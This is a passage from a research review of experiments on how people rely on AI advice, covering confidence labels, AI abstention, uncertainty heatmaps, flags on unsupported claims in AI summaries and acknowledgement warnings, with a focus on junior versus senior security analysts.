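These rates combine AI and human advisers. The study's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high (14% for cadets and 23% for the public), so the ratio between the rates for the two labels is more reliable than the percentages.

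Kahn and colleagues tested the label's effect separately in each group and found it significant for cadets but not for the public. A rough calculation that treats every decision as independent puts the difference between the two effects at 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% range of about 1 to 6, so the cadets probably did respond more strongly. But the label also affected the public in general, raising switching after AI advice by 1.7 points across all 9,000 adults in the original survey.

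Skill may explain part of the difference. Suppose participants assume that a tested adviser is right 90% of the time and an untested one 70%. Someone who is right 52% of the time should then follow both, regardless of the label, while someone who is right 77% of the time should follow only the tested one. This fits the original survey, in which the label mattered mainly to people who had done well in practice. But skill can't be the whole explanation, because by the same reasoning the public should have switched whenever an adviser disagreed with them. That happened in about half the rounds, and they switched far less often.

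Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response to the label as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It is sensible to trust a tested system more than an untested one in practice, but in this experiment the researchers decided at random whether each recommendation was right. The "tested" advisers were therefore no more accurate than the others, and paying attention to the label could not have improved anyone's answers.

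### Did the cadets make fewer errors?

Kahn and colleagues counted errors in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see every feature they needed. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Both groups rejected correct advice about equally often (44.4% for the cadets and 45.1% for the public).

The percentages for wrong advice look small because they are calculated over all trials, including those in which the AI was right. In trials with wrong advice only, the cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjustment for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex. The cadets' advantage may be larger than this, since they probably had more correct first answers that wrong advice could overturn. If both groups were as accurate in these trials as in practice, wrong advice overturned about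 11% of the cadets' correct answers and 35% of the public's.

The figures for right advice are harder to interpret because they probably include trials in which participants already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. Only about half the advice was right, so a rejection rate of 45% of all trials would otherwise mean that participants turned down roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. The number of trials also matches all the easier rounds with AI advice, not just the disagreements. The similar percentages are therefore weak evidence that the cadets were as averse to right advice as the public.

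Kahn and colleagues did not split the errors by label, so the experiment can't show whether the "tested" label led cadets to accept more wrong advice. The label was also a general description, not a confidence score for each case.

The comparison is also a poor stand-in for junior and senior analysts. The cadets had military training, but they were students with an average age of about 23, and none was a senior analyst. The public respondents came from nine countries and answered in 2022, while the cadets came from one academy and answered in 2025, by which time young people had used AI more.

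Any of these differences could have contributed to the result. In a statistical model that included each person's group, neither practice scores nor AI background predicted who followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues think military and AI training explains the result, but acknowledge they can't prove it.

### An AI that sometimes withholds advice

A system can also convey confidence by abstaining. If it withholds advice when it is unsure, users can take any advice it gives as a sign of confidence.

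In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues tested how people respond to such a system. They had 455 people make eight personal-finance decisions, such as which credit card to choose. Each decision had four or five options, two of them equally good. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their choice, but they never learned whether they had been right.

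For one group, the AI advised on every decision. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when it judged its input to be useful. In fact, they showed the message "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions, chosen at random. On the last two decisions, the AI advised everyone and always recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen. The researchers counted how often participants switched to it.

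All the advice was right in both groups, so any difference had to come from the way people responded to the withheld advice. The researchers classed the 115 participants with the highest ratings of their own financial skill as experts:

| | AI always advised | AI withheld some advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (115) | 38.2% accepted | 53.3% accepted | +15.1 points |
| Everyone else (340) | 73.4% accepted | 68.1% accepted | −5.3 points |

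Averaged over all participants, acceptance was about 64% in both conditions. An experiment that ignored expertise would have found no effect at all.

The fall among the non-experts was not statistically significant on its own. The rise among the experts was borderline (p of about 0.07 before adjustment for other factors, by a rough calculation from the published standard errors). The evidence is stronger that the two changes differed from each other, which was the researchers' preregistered hypothesis.

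### What the interaction term measures

Wolczynski and colleagues tested that difference with a logistic regression, which in its simplest form is:

log-odds of accepting = b₀ + b₁ × abstention + b₂ × expert + b₃ × (abstention × expert)

"Abstention" is 1 if the AI withheld some advice and 0 otherwise, and "expert" is 1 for self-rated experts and 0 for everyone else. The effect of abstention is b₁ for non-experts and b₁ + b₃ for experts, so the interaction term, b₃, is the difference between them.

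In the table, the odds of accepting rose from 0.62 (38.2 to 61.8) to 1.14 among experts, so abstention multiplied them by 1.85. Among the others, the odds fell from 2.76 to 2.13, so abstention multiplied them by 0.77. Dividing 1.85 by 0.77 gives 2.4, which matches the published b₃ of 0.888 (p = 0.027), since e^0.888 is also 2.4. The change in acceptance was about 20 percentage points higher among experts than among the others.

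An interaction term can be positive because abstention raised acceptance among experts and made no difference to anyone else. The data are compatible with this explanation, so the positive term does not show that abstention lowered acceptance among non-experts.

The size of the term depends on the cut-off for counting someone as an expert. With controls for other factors, it was 1.05 at the main cut-off. It was smaller and not significant at two lower cut-offs, and it reached 2.07 at the highest, where only 30 people counted as experts. A version that used the full range of self-ratings instead of a cut-off was also significant, though less clearly.

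When the researchers replaced self-rated expertise with participants' accuracy before they saw advice, the interaction disappeared. An overconfident junior might therefore respond like the self-rated "experts", and a senior who doubts herself might respond like the participants who rated themselves lower. However, the researchers measured accuracy on only two to six questions per person, and such a noisy measure of skill could easily have hidden a real effect.

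### The cognitive-burden account

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the result to cognitive burden, the mental effort of comparing each recommendation with one's own judgement. People who feel expert already have a view, so each recommendation gives them an extra question to settle, and after enough of these they stop engaging. People who feel less expert find the decision itself hard and use the advice to make it easier, so withholding advice does not reduce their burden.

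The ratings of mental effort fit this account. On a five-point scale, experts reported a burden of 2.64 when the AI always gave advice and 2.14 when it sometimes gave none. The others reported 2.81 in both conditions.

Abstention also seems to have kept acceptance from falling rather than raised it. For decisions that experts had initially got wrong, acceptance was similar in the two groups of experts before the AI first withheld advice (61% with abstention and 57% without). Afterwards it was 67% with abstention and 41% without. The comparison covers only 182 decisions, but it suggests that constant advice can tire experts within about 15 minutes, even when the advice is good.

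In the statistical model, however, lower burden accounted for only 2.3 of the roughly 15 percentage points by which experts' acceptance rose. The model assumed that any effect not explained by burden was the same for experts and non-experts. Since the two groups moved in opposite directions, that assumption is doubtful, and the model can't show what produced the rest of the experts' rise. Participants rated their burden at the end, so those who had rejected a lot of advice may have remembered the task as more tiring.

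Another possible cause is that experts grew tired of being contradicted, rather than of receiving advice. On two of the decisions where one group might see no advice, the other group's AI always recommended a good alternative to whatever the participant had chosen. Over the first six decisions, the AI contradicted people about three times when it always advised and once when it didn't. However, experts whom the AI had contradicted more often were no less likely to accept its later advice. This counts against the explanation, though the comparison included only 55 experts.

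Abstention does not seem to have worked as a confidence indicator in this experiment, because experts showed no clear sign of having more confidence in the advice that remained. It may have helped mainly by giving them less advice to consider.

The experiment also could not show whether abstention protects against automation bias. All the advice was correct, so greater acceptance meant less under-reliance. If the AI were sometimes wrong, experts' greater willingness to accept its advice could lead them to accept more errors. But a real system that withheld its least reliable advice, rather than a random selection, would leave fewer errors to accept.

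### Uncertainty maps for spinal scans

*Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the evidence closest to a test across professional ranks. The study's AI outlines areas of infection on MRI scans of the spine and can also show a heatmap of its uncertainty about each part of the image. To produce the map, it analyses the same scan many times with parts of its network randomly switched off, and marks where the results vary.

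Nine physicians each reviewed 30 scans, half with the outline alone and half with the heatmap as well. There were three physicians at each rank. They rated their trust in the outline from 1 to 5:

| Rank | Trust without heatmap | Trust with heatmap | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 2.8 | 3.7 | +0.9 |
| Attending physicians | 3.3 | 4.0 | +0.7 |
| Associate chief physicians | 3.5 | 3.9 | +0.4 |

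The differences between ranks were statistically significant (p = 0.015). But each group had three physicians, so one person who liked the heatmap could account for much of a group's change, and Duan and colleagues treat the pattern as a hypothesis for larger studies to test. The residents also started with the lowest trust, so they had the most room to rise. With the heatmap, all three ranks had similar levels of trust.

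Across all ranks, the average review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. The physicians also rated the quality of the outlines at 3.7 instead of 3.4, although adding a heatmap did not change the outline.

### Why trust is not accuracy

Duan and colleagues did not measure whether the heatmap helped physicians find mistakes. They chose ten scans with good outlines, ten with middling ones and ten with poor ones. A useful indicator should raise trust in the good outlines and lower it in the poor ones, which could leave average trust unchanged. The published averages rose, but they do not show which outlines the physicians trusted more, so the heatmap may also have raised trust in the poor ones.

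The faster reviews are ambiguous in the same way, because spending less time saves effort on a good outline but may mean missing a mistake in a poor one. The heatmap marked the faulty area in four of the five scans with the most obvious failures. It missed the fifth, where a resident who had learned to rely on the heatmap might have done worse with it than without it.

Confidence and accuracy have diverged in other experiments. When Cohen and colleagues added explanations to the AI's puzzle answers, students' average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5, but the students did not get more puzzles right. In the autism study by Leroy and colleagues, clinicians tended to be more confident with the software than without it, but their confidence did not track whether its suggestion was right.

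A dental experiment suggests that AI may make doubt a less useful warning of error, especially for junior or less specialised readers. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, dental students, general dentists and dental radiologists graded early tooth decay and rated their own confidence. Without AI, all three groups were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. With AI, they became more confident in both cases. The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers shrank among students and general dentists, while radiologists kept a clearer separation.

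That experiment compared AI support with no support and did not isolate a confidence score, so it can't show how a score would affect people. Unlike the spinal study, though, it measured whether people were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

Displays of uncertainty can also make people less sure of their own decisions, as they did for the nurse schedulers in the previous section. This confidence is different from trust in the AI. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, the 16 schedulers who received AI advice without an explanation accepted less of it the more confident they felt (a correlation of −0.67). An indicator could therefore raise people's confidence in their decisions while lowering their trust in the AI, or the reverse.

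### Confidence bars for security alerts

One small experiment used the kind of work in this report's opening example. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, had 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a security background classify simulated alerts as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives. Every participant judged four alerts with each of four displays:

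| What accompanied the AI's recommendation | Correct | Time per alert | Mental workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 |
| Short written explanation | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 |
| What would have changed the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 |
| Confidence bar with an optional explanation | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 |

The confidence bar took the least effort but gave the worst results. In that condition, 42% of participants said they glanced at the display and rarely looked at the details. One possible reason is that a bar shows an analyst how sure the AI is but gives her nothing to check, while an explanation that names the login address at least shows her which log entry to open.

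Every condition in the experiment included some display, so it can't show whether a confidence bar is better than no display. It also doesn't report accuracy separately for analysts and students. Rajhans reports that novices sometimes accepted written explanations uncritically, while professionals preferred explanations they could inspect or adjust, but gives no numbers.

The design advice that follows is hard to reconcile with those observations. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, recommends written explanations as the main display for juniors, although novices were said to over-trust that format. Seniors would get confidence scores and an explanation of what would change the system's recommendation. Matching displays to experience may be a good idea, but this experiment offers little support for matching them this way.

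### A larger study that found no effect of experience

The small studies may exaggerate how much seniority matters. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) compared how 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. Even after a correction for measurement noise, the half who benefited most from the AI reduced their average error by 0.47 points on a 100-point scale, while the other half increased theirs by 0.36.

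Yu and colleagues found no significant difference between radiologists with up to six years' experience and those with more, so experience did not explain who was in which half. Neither specialising in chest imaging nor having used AI tools before made a significant difference. The accuracy of the AI's prediction mattered more.

Yu and colleagues also found a problem with grouping people by measured skill. When they used the same X-rays to measure both skill and benefit, weaker radiologists appeared to gain much more from AI. When they measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another, the relationship between the two was no longer significant. The apparent difference was largely due to luck, which may also have exaggerated the losses of the best mammogram readers described earlier.

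This null result does not settle the question about confidence indicators, because Yu and colleagues did not vary whether radiologists saw one. The less experienced half had up to six years in the job, so they were not really beginners. The study does show that a plausible difference between juniors and seniors can be absent in a sample much larger than nine physicians.

### Comparisons that nobody has made yet

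Many studies show a confidence score to both juniors and seniors without isolating its effect. In *Cervical lymph node metastasis prediction from papillary thyroid carcinoma US videos*, for example, two junior, two intermediate and two senior radiologists judged ultrasound videos, then judged them again with the AI's probability and a heatmap. Nobody saw the AI's prediction without the probability, so any improvement could have come from the prediction, the probability, the heatmap or the second look.

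Other experiments leave out the confidence score. Roser and colleagues did not show endoscopists the AI's confidence, although they suggest that future studies should. When wrong AI advice led doctors to abandon a correct diagnosis, the doctors tended to be less confident, and the AI's output was often unstable. A warning about this instability might have helped in those cases, unless the doctors had no better answer of their own.

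The West Point label also remains untested among experienced professionals. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, the researchers did not tell the physicians whether the AI was validated or experimental. They suspect the physicians assumed it was validated and followed it partly for that reason.

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes a suitable experiment for security work, in which 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners would sort alerts with different confidence displays. The paper leaves the experiment for future work. With 15 practitioners, it could detect only a large difference between the groups.

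## Do flags on unsupported claims help analysts catch errors?

A flag on an unsupported claim shows an analyst which sentence to check, while a confidence score for a whole summary can only warn her that something in it may be wrong. In several experiments, people caught more errors when marks pointed to the right words or when the evidence was close at hand. The risk is that they check unmarked text less carefully. Almost no research compares how junior and senior analysts respond to flags, and the closest evidence comes from students using spell-checkers.

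### How a detector produces a flag

A typical detector works in four steps:

1. It splits the text into separate claims. "The login came through the VPN and matched the user's normal hours" contains two.
2. It searches the sources for the passages most relevant to each claim.
3. It tests whether those passages support the claim, usually with a language model.
4. It marks the claims that fail the test.

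Step 3 often tests for textual entailment, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. *AgenticSum* (2026), which describes a system for summarising clinical notes, uses a strict version. Under such a test, a log entry that only mentions the VPN would not support the claim that this particular login came through it.

An unsupported claim may still be true. If the AI summary in the opening example also included a claim that the employee was travelling, and the logs contained nothing about travel, that claim would be unsupported but could be true. The claim about the VPN is worse because the logs contradict it. A supported claim can also be false if the source is wrong. Sometimes support exists but the search in step 2 misses it. A flag therefore means only that the detector found no support, and the analyst still has to find out why.

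Designers must also decide which claims need support. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) separates statements that the hospital record doesn't support, statements that contradict it and statements that are medically wrong. It exempts the general medical advice that patient summaries often contain. Most of the errors were unsupported facts.

Detectors miss many errors, especially subtle ones. In *LongNovel* (2026), a test on summaries of novels, the best result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was catching 79% of invented events, and the best for GPT-5.2 was catching 83% of wrong numbers. Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones probably do better. All the models tested had more trouble when a summary described real events but changed their order or causes. This is worrying for security work, where the order of two logins can decide whether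 an alert is harmless. Detection also depends on the instructions. In *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a test on summaries of conversations, models were poor at picking out faulty sentences with simple prompts and significantly better with prompts that defined the types of error.

A detector can look for omissions, such as the second account in the opening example, by checking whether the summary covers each part of the source. GPT-5 did well at this in *DIAL-SUMMER*, where it had to find parts of a conversation that were missing from the summary.

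### Missed flags and false flags

In a hypothetical example, an AI report contains 100 claims, 10 of them unsupported. A detector flags 70% of the unsupported claims and 5% of the supported ones. On average, it flags 11.5 claims, including 7 of the unsupported ones, and misses the other 3.

Suppose a junior who reads the whole report without flags would find 4 of the 10 errors, and a senior would find 8. Suppose also that anyone who checks a flagged claim correctly judges whether it is supported, and that the errors the detector misses are no harder for people to find than the others.

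| Errors found, out of 10 | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, no flags | 4 | 8 |
| Checks only the flagged claims | 7 | 7 |
| Checks the flagged claims and reads the rest as carefully as before | 8.2 | 9.4 |

With flags, the junior catches more errors whether he checks only the flagged claims or also reads the rest, and checking only the flagged claims cuts his checks from 100 to about 12. The senior catches one fewer error if she checks only the flagged claims, because she is better than the detector at finding errors. If she also reads the rest, she catches more errors than she would without flags as long as she finds more than one of the 3 the detector misses. She would find 2.4 of those 3 without flags, so she can read the rest less carefully and still gain.

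The assumption about unmarked errors is optimistic. A detector is likely to miss the same subtle errors that people miss, so the true figures in the last row are probably lower. The junior analyst may also misjudge some of the claims he checks.

As the AI improves and makes fewer unsupported claims, a larger share of the flags will be false. If only 2 of the 100 claims were unsupported, the same detector would flag about 6 claims, and fewer than a quarter of those flags would be correct. An analyst who has dismissed several false flags in a row may stop checking flagged claims.

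### Passages help more than a verdict

The detector has to retrieve passages anyway, so a designer can show the analyst those passages, a verdict on whether they support the claim, or both. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of help in an experiment with 162 members of the public. Participants judged whether 15 AI-generated answers about three articles on wildlife conservation were correct. The answers covered points such as where a study took place and what it found, and about 30% were wrong.

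One group got the full article. Another got the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer. The third got only a language model's explanation of whether the answer was correct.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | LLM's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| AI answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
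| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The last two rows are a rough calculation from the published averages, assuming that exactly 30% of answers were wrong. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, even though the verdict made people much worse at catching errors. People with the verdict accepted nearly every right answer, which made up for most of the wrong answers they accepted. If only 10% of answers had been wrong and people had behaved as they did in the study, the verdict group would have had the highest overall accuracy while still missing 60% of the errors.

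People given the paragraphs took over a quarter less time and caught errors at least as well. But they also rejected more correct answers, perhaps because the paragraphs did not always contain enough to confirm them. This happened mainly with answers that listed or summarised several points. On those answers, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with the verdict. They were also more accurate than people with the paragraphs, but that difference could be due to chance.

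The experiment probably exaggerates the danger of verdicts. Irons and colleagues told participants that a second AI would check each answer, when in fact they had instructed it to justify the answer. It mostly did, but it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong. A real detector looks for unsupported claims, so its verdicts should mislead people less often, though it could still mislead them when it wrongly declares an error supported. The participants also had no stake in the data, and the researchers suggest that professional data curators might accept fewer of the model's explanations.

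### Sources and contradictions

A link to a source costs the designer less than a flag but leaves the reader with more work. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested links and explanations with 308 people, who answered hard yes-or-no style questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Each participant saw right and wrong answers with and without a supporting explanation, and with and without three links. The table shows how often people agreed with the AI:

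| What accompanied the AI's answer | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People often agreed with wrong answers because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. Sources made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones.

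But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 37% of the time if they opened a source and 24% of the time if they didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so part of that difference may reflect who clicked. Even participants who opened a source usually answered incorrectly in these cases, although the linked pages were mostly accurate.

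People also agreed less often with wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself (70%) than when it was consistent (83%). One of Theta's explanations, for example, included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only three explanations contained a contradiction, so the particular questions may account for some of the gap. If contradictions do make people less likely to accept wrong answers, a detector could help by flagging them, which doesn't require searching any source.

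Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) offer an explanation for these results in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of AI tools that organisations provide, such as service chatbots and assistants for employees. They argue that sources make an answer easier to check, while explanations can make it feel complete without making it easier to check.

Blanchard and colleagues also distinguish scepticism (realising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it, with or without success) and reliance. A flag could fail at any of these points. An analyst might ignore it, check the wrong log entry, or find the error but leave the conclusion unchanged. Most research doesn't show which of these failures occurred. In the review's main table, Blanchard and colleagues mark all 18 studies as examining reliance, six as examining verification and only two as examining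 scepticism.

### Trials of highlighting

The most encouraging results come from an early trial, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), in which 120 people chose between pairs of cars with help from a search tool based on GPT-3. On the last pair, the tool's first answer usually contained a wrong measurement. Only 26% of people who saw plain text chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw doubtful numbers in red and 58% of those who also saw confident numbers in green. Highlighting made little difference to accuracy on the earlier pairs, where the tool was right.

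Highlighting worked by getting people to ask follow-up questions. Among those who had requested the whole comparison in a single query on the last pair, 15 of 31 people with highlighting asked a useful follow-up question, compared with 2 of 19 without it.

This was close to a best case because the researchers had given the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one about the last pair. Red therefore marked real errors most of the time, and people who asked again got the right number. But an analyst who checks a flagged claim against incomplete logs may not be able to tell whether it is correct.

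Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, found a less favourable result with 400 online workers, who received AI advice that was wrong half the time. On logic questions from a law-school admission test, highlighting helped people keep their own answer when the advice was wrong. But they also tended to take less of the right advice, and the balance between the two did not improve significantly. Highlighting also brought no overall improvement on a quantity estimation task.

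A standing reminder to verify the AI's output improved the balance on the logic questions, but not on the estimates. The improvement is surprising because Blanchard and colleagues found only weak and mixed evidence that general warnings help.

In both trials, the colours marked words to which the language model had assigned a low probability. The colours therefore indicated confidence in parts of an answer, not whether sources supported them, and a model can assign a high probability to a claim that no source supports. The results show how people respond to marks within a text, but not how well a tool that detects unsupported claims would work.

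In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024) had 34 employees of a large company edit AI-written answers to questions about staff policies, with the policy document on screen. Half of the answers had no basis in the document. For some participants, the screen highlighted the sentences in the document that most resembled the AI's answer.

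The highlighting did not detectably reduce the harm from unsupported answers, but the study divided only 34 people among three kinds of help and could easily have missed a moderate benefit. One participant complained that the highlighting almost never picked out the part that contained the answer. This could happen because the method measured similarity, and an invented answer about leave will resemble many sentences about leave. A detector that stops at step 2 can therefore make an unsupported claim look as if it has a source.

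Even without help, the employees could mostly tell when the AI was wrong. They used some of its text in 92% of answers when it was right and 13% when it was wrong. Checking was probably easy because the document beside the answer was short. An analyst with thousands of log entries may not find it as easy.

### Professionals who disliked the highlights

The best evidence on skilled workers comes from professional translators. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 24 translators correct machine translations into Italian or Dutch, some with likely errors highlighted and some without. The researchers had planted 13 serious errors, such as altered numbers and reversed meanings. Translators with highlights corrected 16–20% more of these errors.

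Most of these translators nonetheless felt that the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Several found the highlights distracting because they often marked correct text. Some noticed that the system had missed errors, so they ignored it and checked every sentence. Checking every sentence takes longer, but in the worked example it also protects a senior analyst from errors the detector misses.

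Professionals were unenthusiastic even about highlights based on other professionals' corrections, so a more accurate detector may not be enough to persuade experienced users to welcome highlights.

Translators into Italian also changed more than twice as much text with highlights as without, while translators into Dutch changed about a third less. Each combination of language and highlight had only three translators, so individual habits may explain part of these differences. The Italian result suggests that flags can prompt extra changes, some of which may be unnecessary.

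### What people assume about unmarked text

When some statements carry a warning, people may believe the unflagged ones more than they should. Researchers call this the implied truth effect. In the *Iffy-Or-Not* study (2025) of a tool that highlights faulty arguments on web pages, one participant worried that readers would assume the rest of the text was fine.

Labels on AI-generated images may have a similar effect. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports that labels seemed to shift people's attention away from conventional misinformation, which had no label. They also made people less willing to believe true claims paired with labelled images. The study suggests the implied truth effect as one possible explanation, but also cites Altay and Gilardi's earlier work on headline labels, which found no such spillover.

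What people infer from a missing mark depends on what the mark normally means. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 29 participants mentioned rejecting an answer because it had no sources. A missing warning, however, is more likely to reassure people.

When a claim has no flag, an analyst can't tell whether the detector found support for it, missed an error in it, or never tested it. An interface could mark passed, failed and untested claims differently, which would show analysts which claims were never tested but not which errors the detector missed. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), people preferred a design that coloured every phrase by its factuality score, and the colouring also raised their trust in the AI. But the researchers wrote the scores by hand and assumed they were reliable, so the higher trust doesn't mean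 that people would catch more of the errors a real detector misses.

Another option is to hide the flags until the analyst has read the text once. *Iffy-Or-Not* considers this and warns that people may resist correction after they have formed an opinion.

### Spell-checkers and reading ability

A spell-checker is a familiar kind of flag, and researchers have compared its effects on stronger and weaker readers. In a University of Pittsburgh study that The Daily Northwestern (2003) reported, 33 undergraduates proofread a business letter with or without Microsoft Word's spelling and grammar checks. The table shows the average number of errors:

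| Verbal test scores | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 5 | 16 |
| Lower | 12.3 | 17 |

The software made both groups perform worse and removed most of the stronger readers' advantage. These results come from about eight students per group, and the software of 2003 was crude.

Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, compare the Pittsburgh findings with evidence that computer-aided mammography worsened the performance of the most skilled readers. In both cases, the more able people were more likely to miss an error that the tool had missed. They suggest that a skilled reader hesitates over a difficult case, then decides nothing is wrong because the tool has not marked anything.

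Their own experiment tested how readily a tool should raise flags. Forty-seven people, mostly students, corrected texts with a simulated spell-checker at two settings. The sensitive setting marked every misspelling but also marked more correct words than the cautious setting, which missed some misspellings. In texts of the same difficulty, the tool made the same number of mistakes at both settings.

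On easy texts, the better editors left 30% fewer errors with the sensitive setting, while the weaker editors did better with the cautious one. On hard texts, the weaker editors did better with the sensitive setting, and the better editors did about equally well with both. This evidence is tentative because the link between ability and the best setting on easy texts was statistically significant in only one of four analyses. There was stronger evidence that the link changed with difficulty.

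If the same is true of AI reports, no single setting will suit every analyst. Letting analysts choose may not solve the problem, because Gadala and colleagues found that participants were no more likely to prefer the setting that had helped them.

### Evidence about junior and senior analysts

None of these experiments on AI-written text compares people with more and less experience of the task. Most participants were members of the public or online workers. The employees in Ashktorab's study had a mixture of jobs. Nearly all the translators in Sarti's study were experienced professionals, and the researchers grouped them by editing speed, not seniority. Blanchard and colleagues also note that there is little research on differences between individuals. The spell-checker studies measured students' ability, not years in a profession.

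We can therefore only infer that flags help juniors more and put seniors at greater risk from unmarked errors. The worked example shows how this could happen, and the spell-checker results are consistent with it. But a junior might gain less than the example suggests if he can't tell whether a log entry supports a flagged claim. A senior might lose nothing if, like some of the translators, she distrusts the flags and keeps reading every line.

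## Does requiring analysts to acknowledge a warning change what they do?

Requiring analysts to acknowledge a warning can change their decisions, but the effect depends largely on what they have to do before continuing. In a large trial, doctors who had to justify antibiotic prescriptions in writing prescribed fewer unnecessary ones. In a laboratory experiment, people who had to pause before using AI advice followed less of the wrong advice, but they probably also benefited less from the right advice. Requiring only a click probably does little, because doctors click past most of the alerts they see. Few studies compare juniors with seniors.

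### Five designs, from least to most effort

In the opening example, the junior analyst closed an alert because an AI summary wrongly placed a login on the company's VPN. Suppose the interface had warned him that the logs did not support this claim. It could have asked him for more or less effort:

| Design | What he has to do | How he could get past it without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Passive notice | Nothing | Ignore it |
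| Click to continue | Click "I have read this warning" | Click out of habit |
| Written reason | Type why he is closing the alert | Copy the summary: "Login came through VPN" |
| Hard stop | Open the log entry before he can close the alert | Open it and look away |
| Own answer first | Record a verdict from the logs before the summary appears | Enter "harmless" and wait for the summary |

A passive notice shows what a warning can achieve without a required acknowledgement. The last design is the most likely to lead an analyst to the second account, which the summary left out, because he would read the logs before the summary could narrow his attention.

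Hospital software has similar categories. *Interventions to improve appropriateness of laboratory testing in the intensive care unit* uses "soft stop" for an alert that a doctor can override, with or without a written reason, and "hard stop" for one that blocks the order altogether. The hard stop in the table is less strict, because the analyst can proceed after opening the evidence.

### Notices that the AI can be wrong

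In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had 175 university students classify tissue images for a fictional disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI suggested an answer for each of 60 images and was wrong on 10 of them, all with the same mix of colours. At the start, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy.

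| Notice | Students' errors when the AI was wrong | Their later estimate of the AI's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 27% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 35% |
| None | 29% | 22% |

The AI's true error rate was 17%. The students without a notice estimated this most accurately but followed wrong advice most often. The notice may therefore have helped by keeping students alert rather than by telling them how often the AI failed. Only the "20% wrong" and no-notice groups differed significantly, and only in the second half of the AI's wrong recommendations.

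The notice did not make students noticeably worse when the AI was right, but the task was so easy that they rarely made mistakes in those cases. In a later experiment, people given AI help and a general warning still made more errors than people working without AI. A warning may also help less on harder cases, where junior analysts can't see the error even when they look for it.

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) compared two messages in an experiment on choosing job applicants with an AI dashboard. People told that the system could make errors checked its information more thoroughly, but people told that they were responsible for the decision did not. This matters for acknowledgement boxes because in many of them users accept responsibility without being told what might be wrong.

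Participants who checked more thoroughly also chose more suitable applicants, but this correlation doesn't show that the message about errors improved anyone's choices.

### Clicking past alerts

Hospitals have long used alerts that need a response. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. In their own study, 112 primary care clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders, such as those for vaccines or tests, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies over three and a half years. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders, and clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

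Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for alert fatigue. One is overload, in which people get too many alerts to sort the useful from the useless. The other is desensitisation, in which people gradually stop responding to an alert they have seen for months.

The results mostly supported the overload explanation. Clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit. At that rate, a clinician who received three more reminders per visit than a colleague would accept them at about a third of the colleague's rate. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats about the same patient within a year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference.

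Acceptance of six new reminders did not fall over time, which is evidence against desensitisation. However, Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

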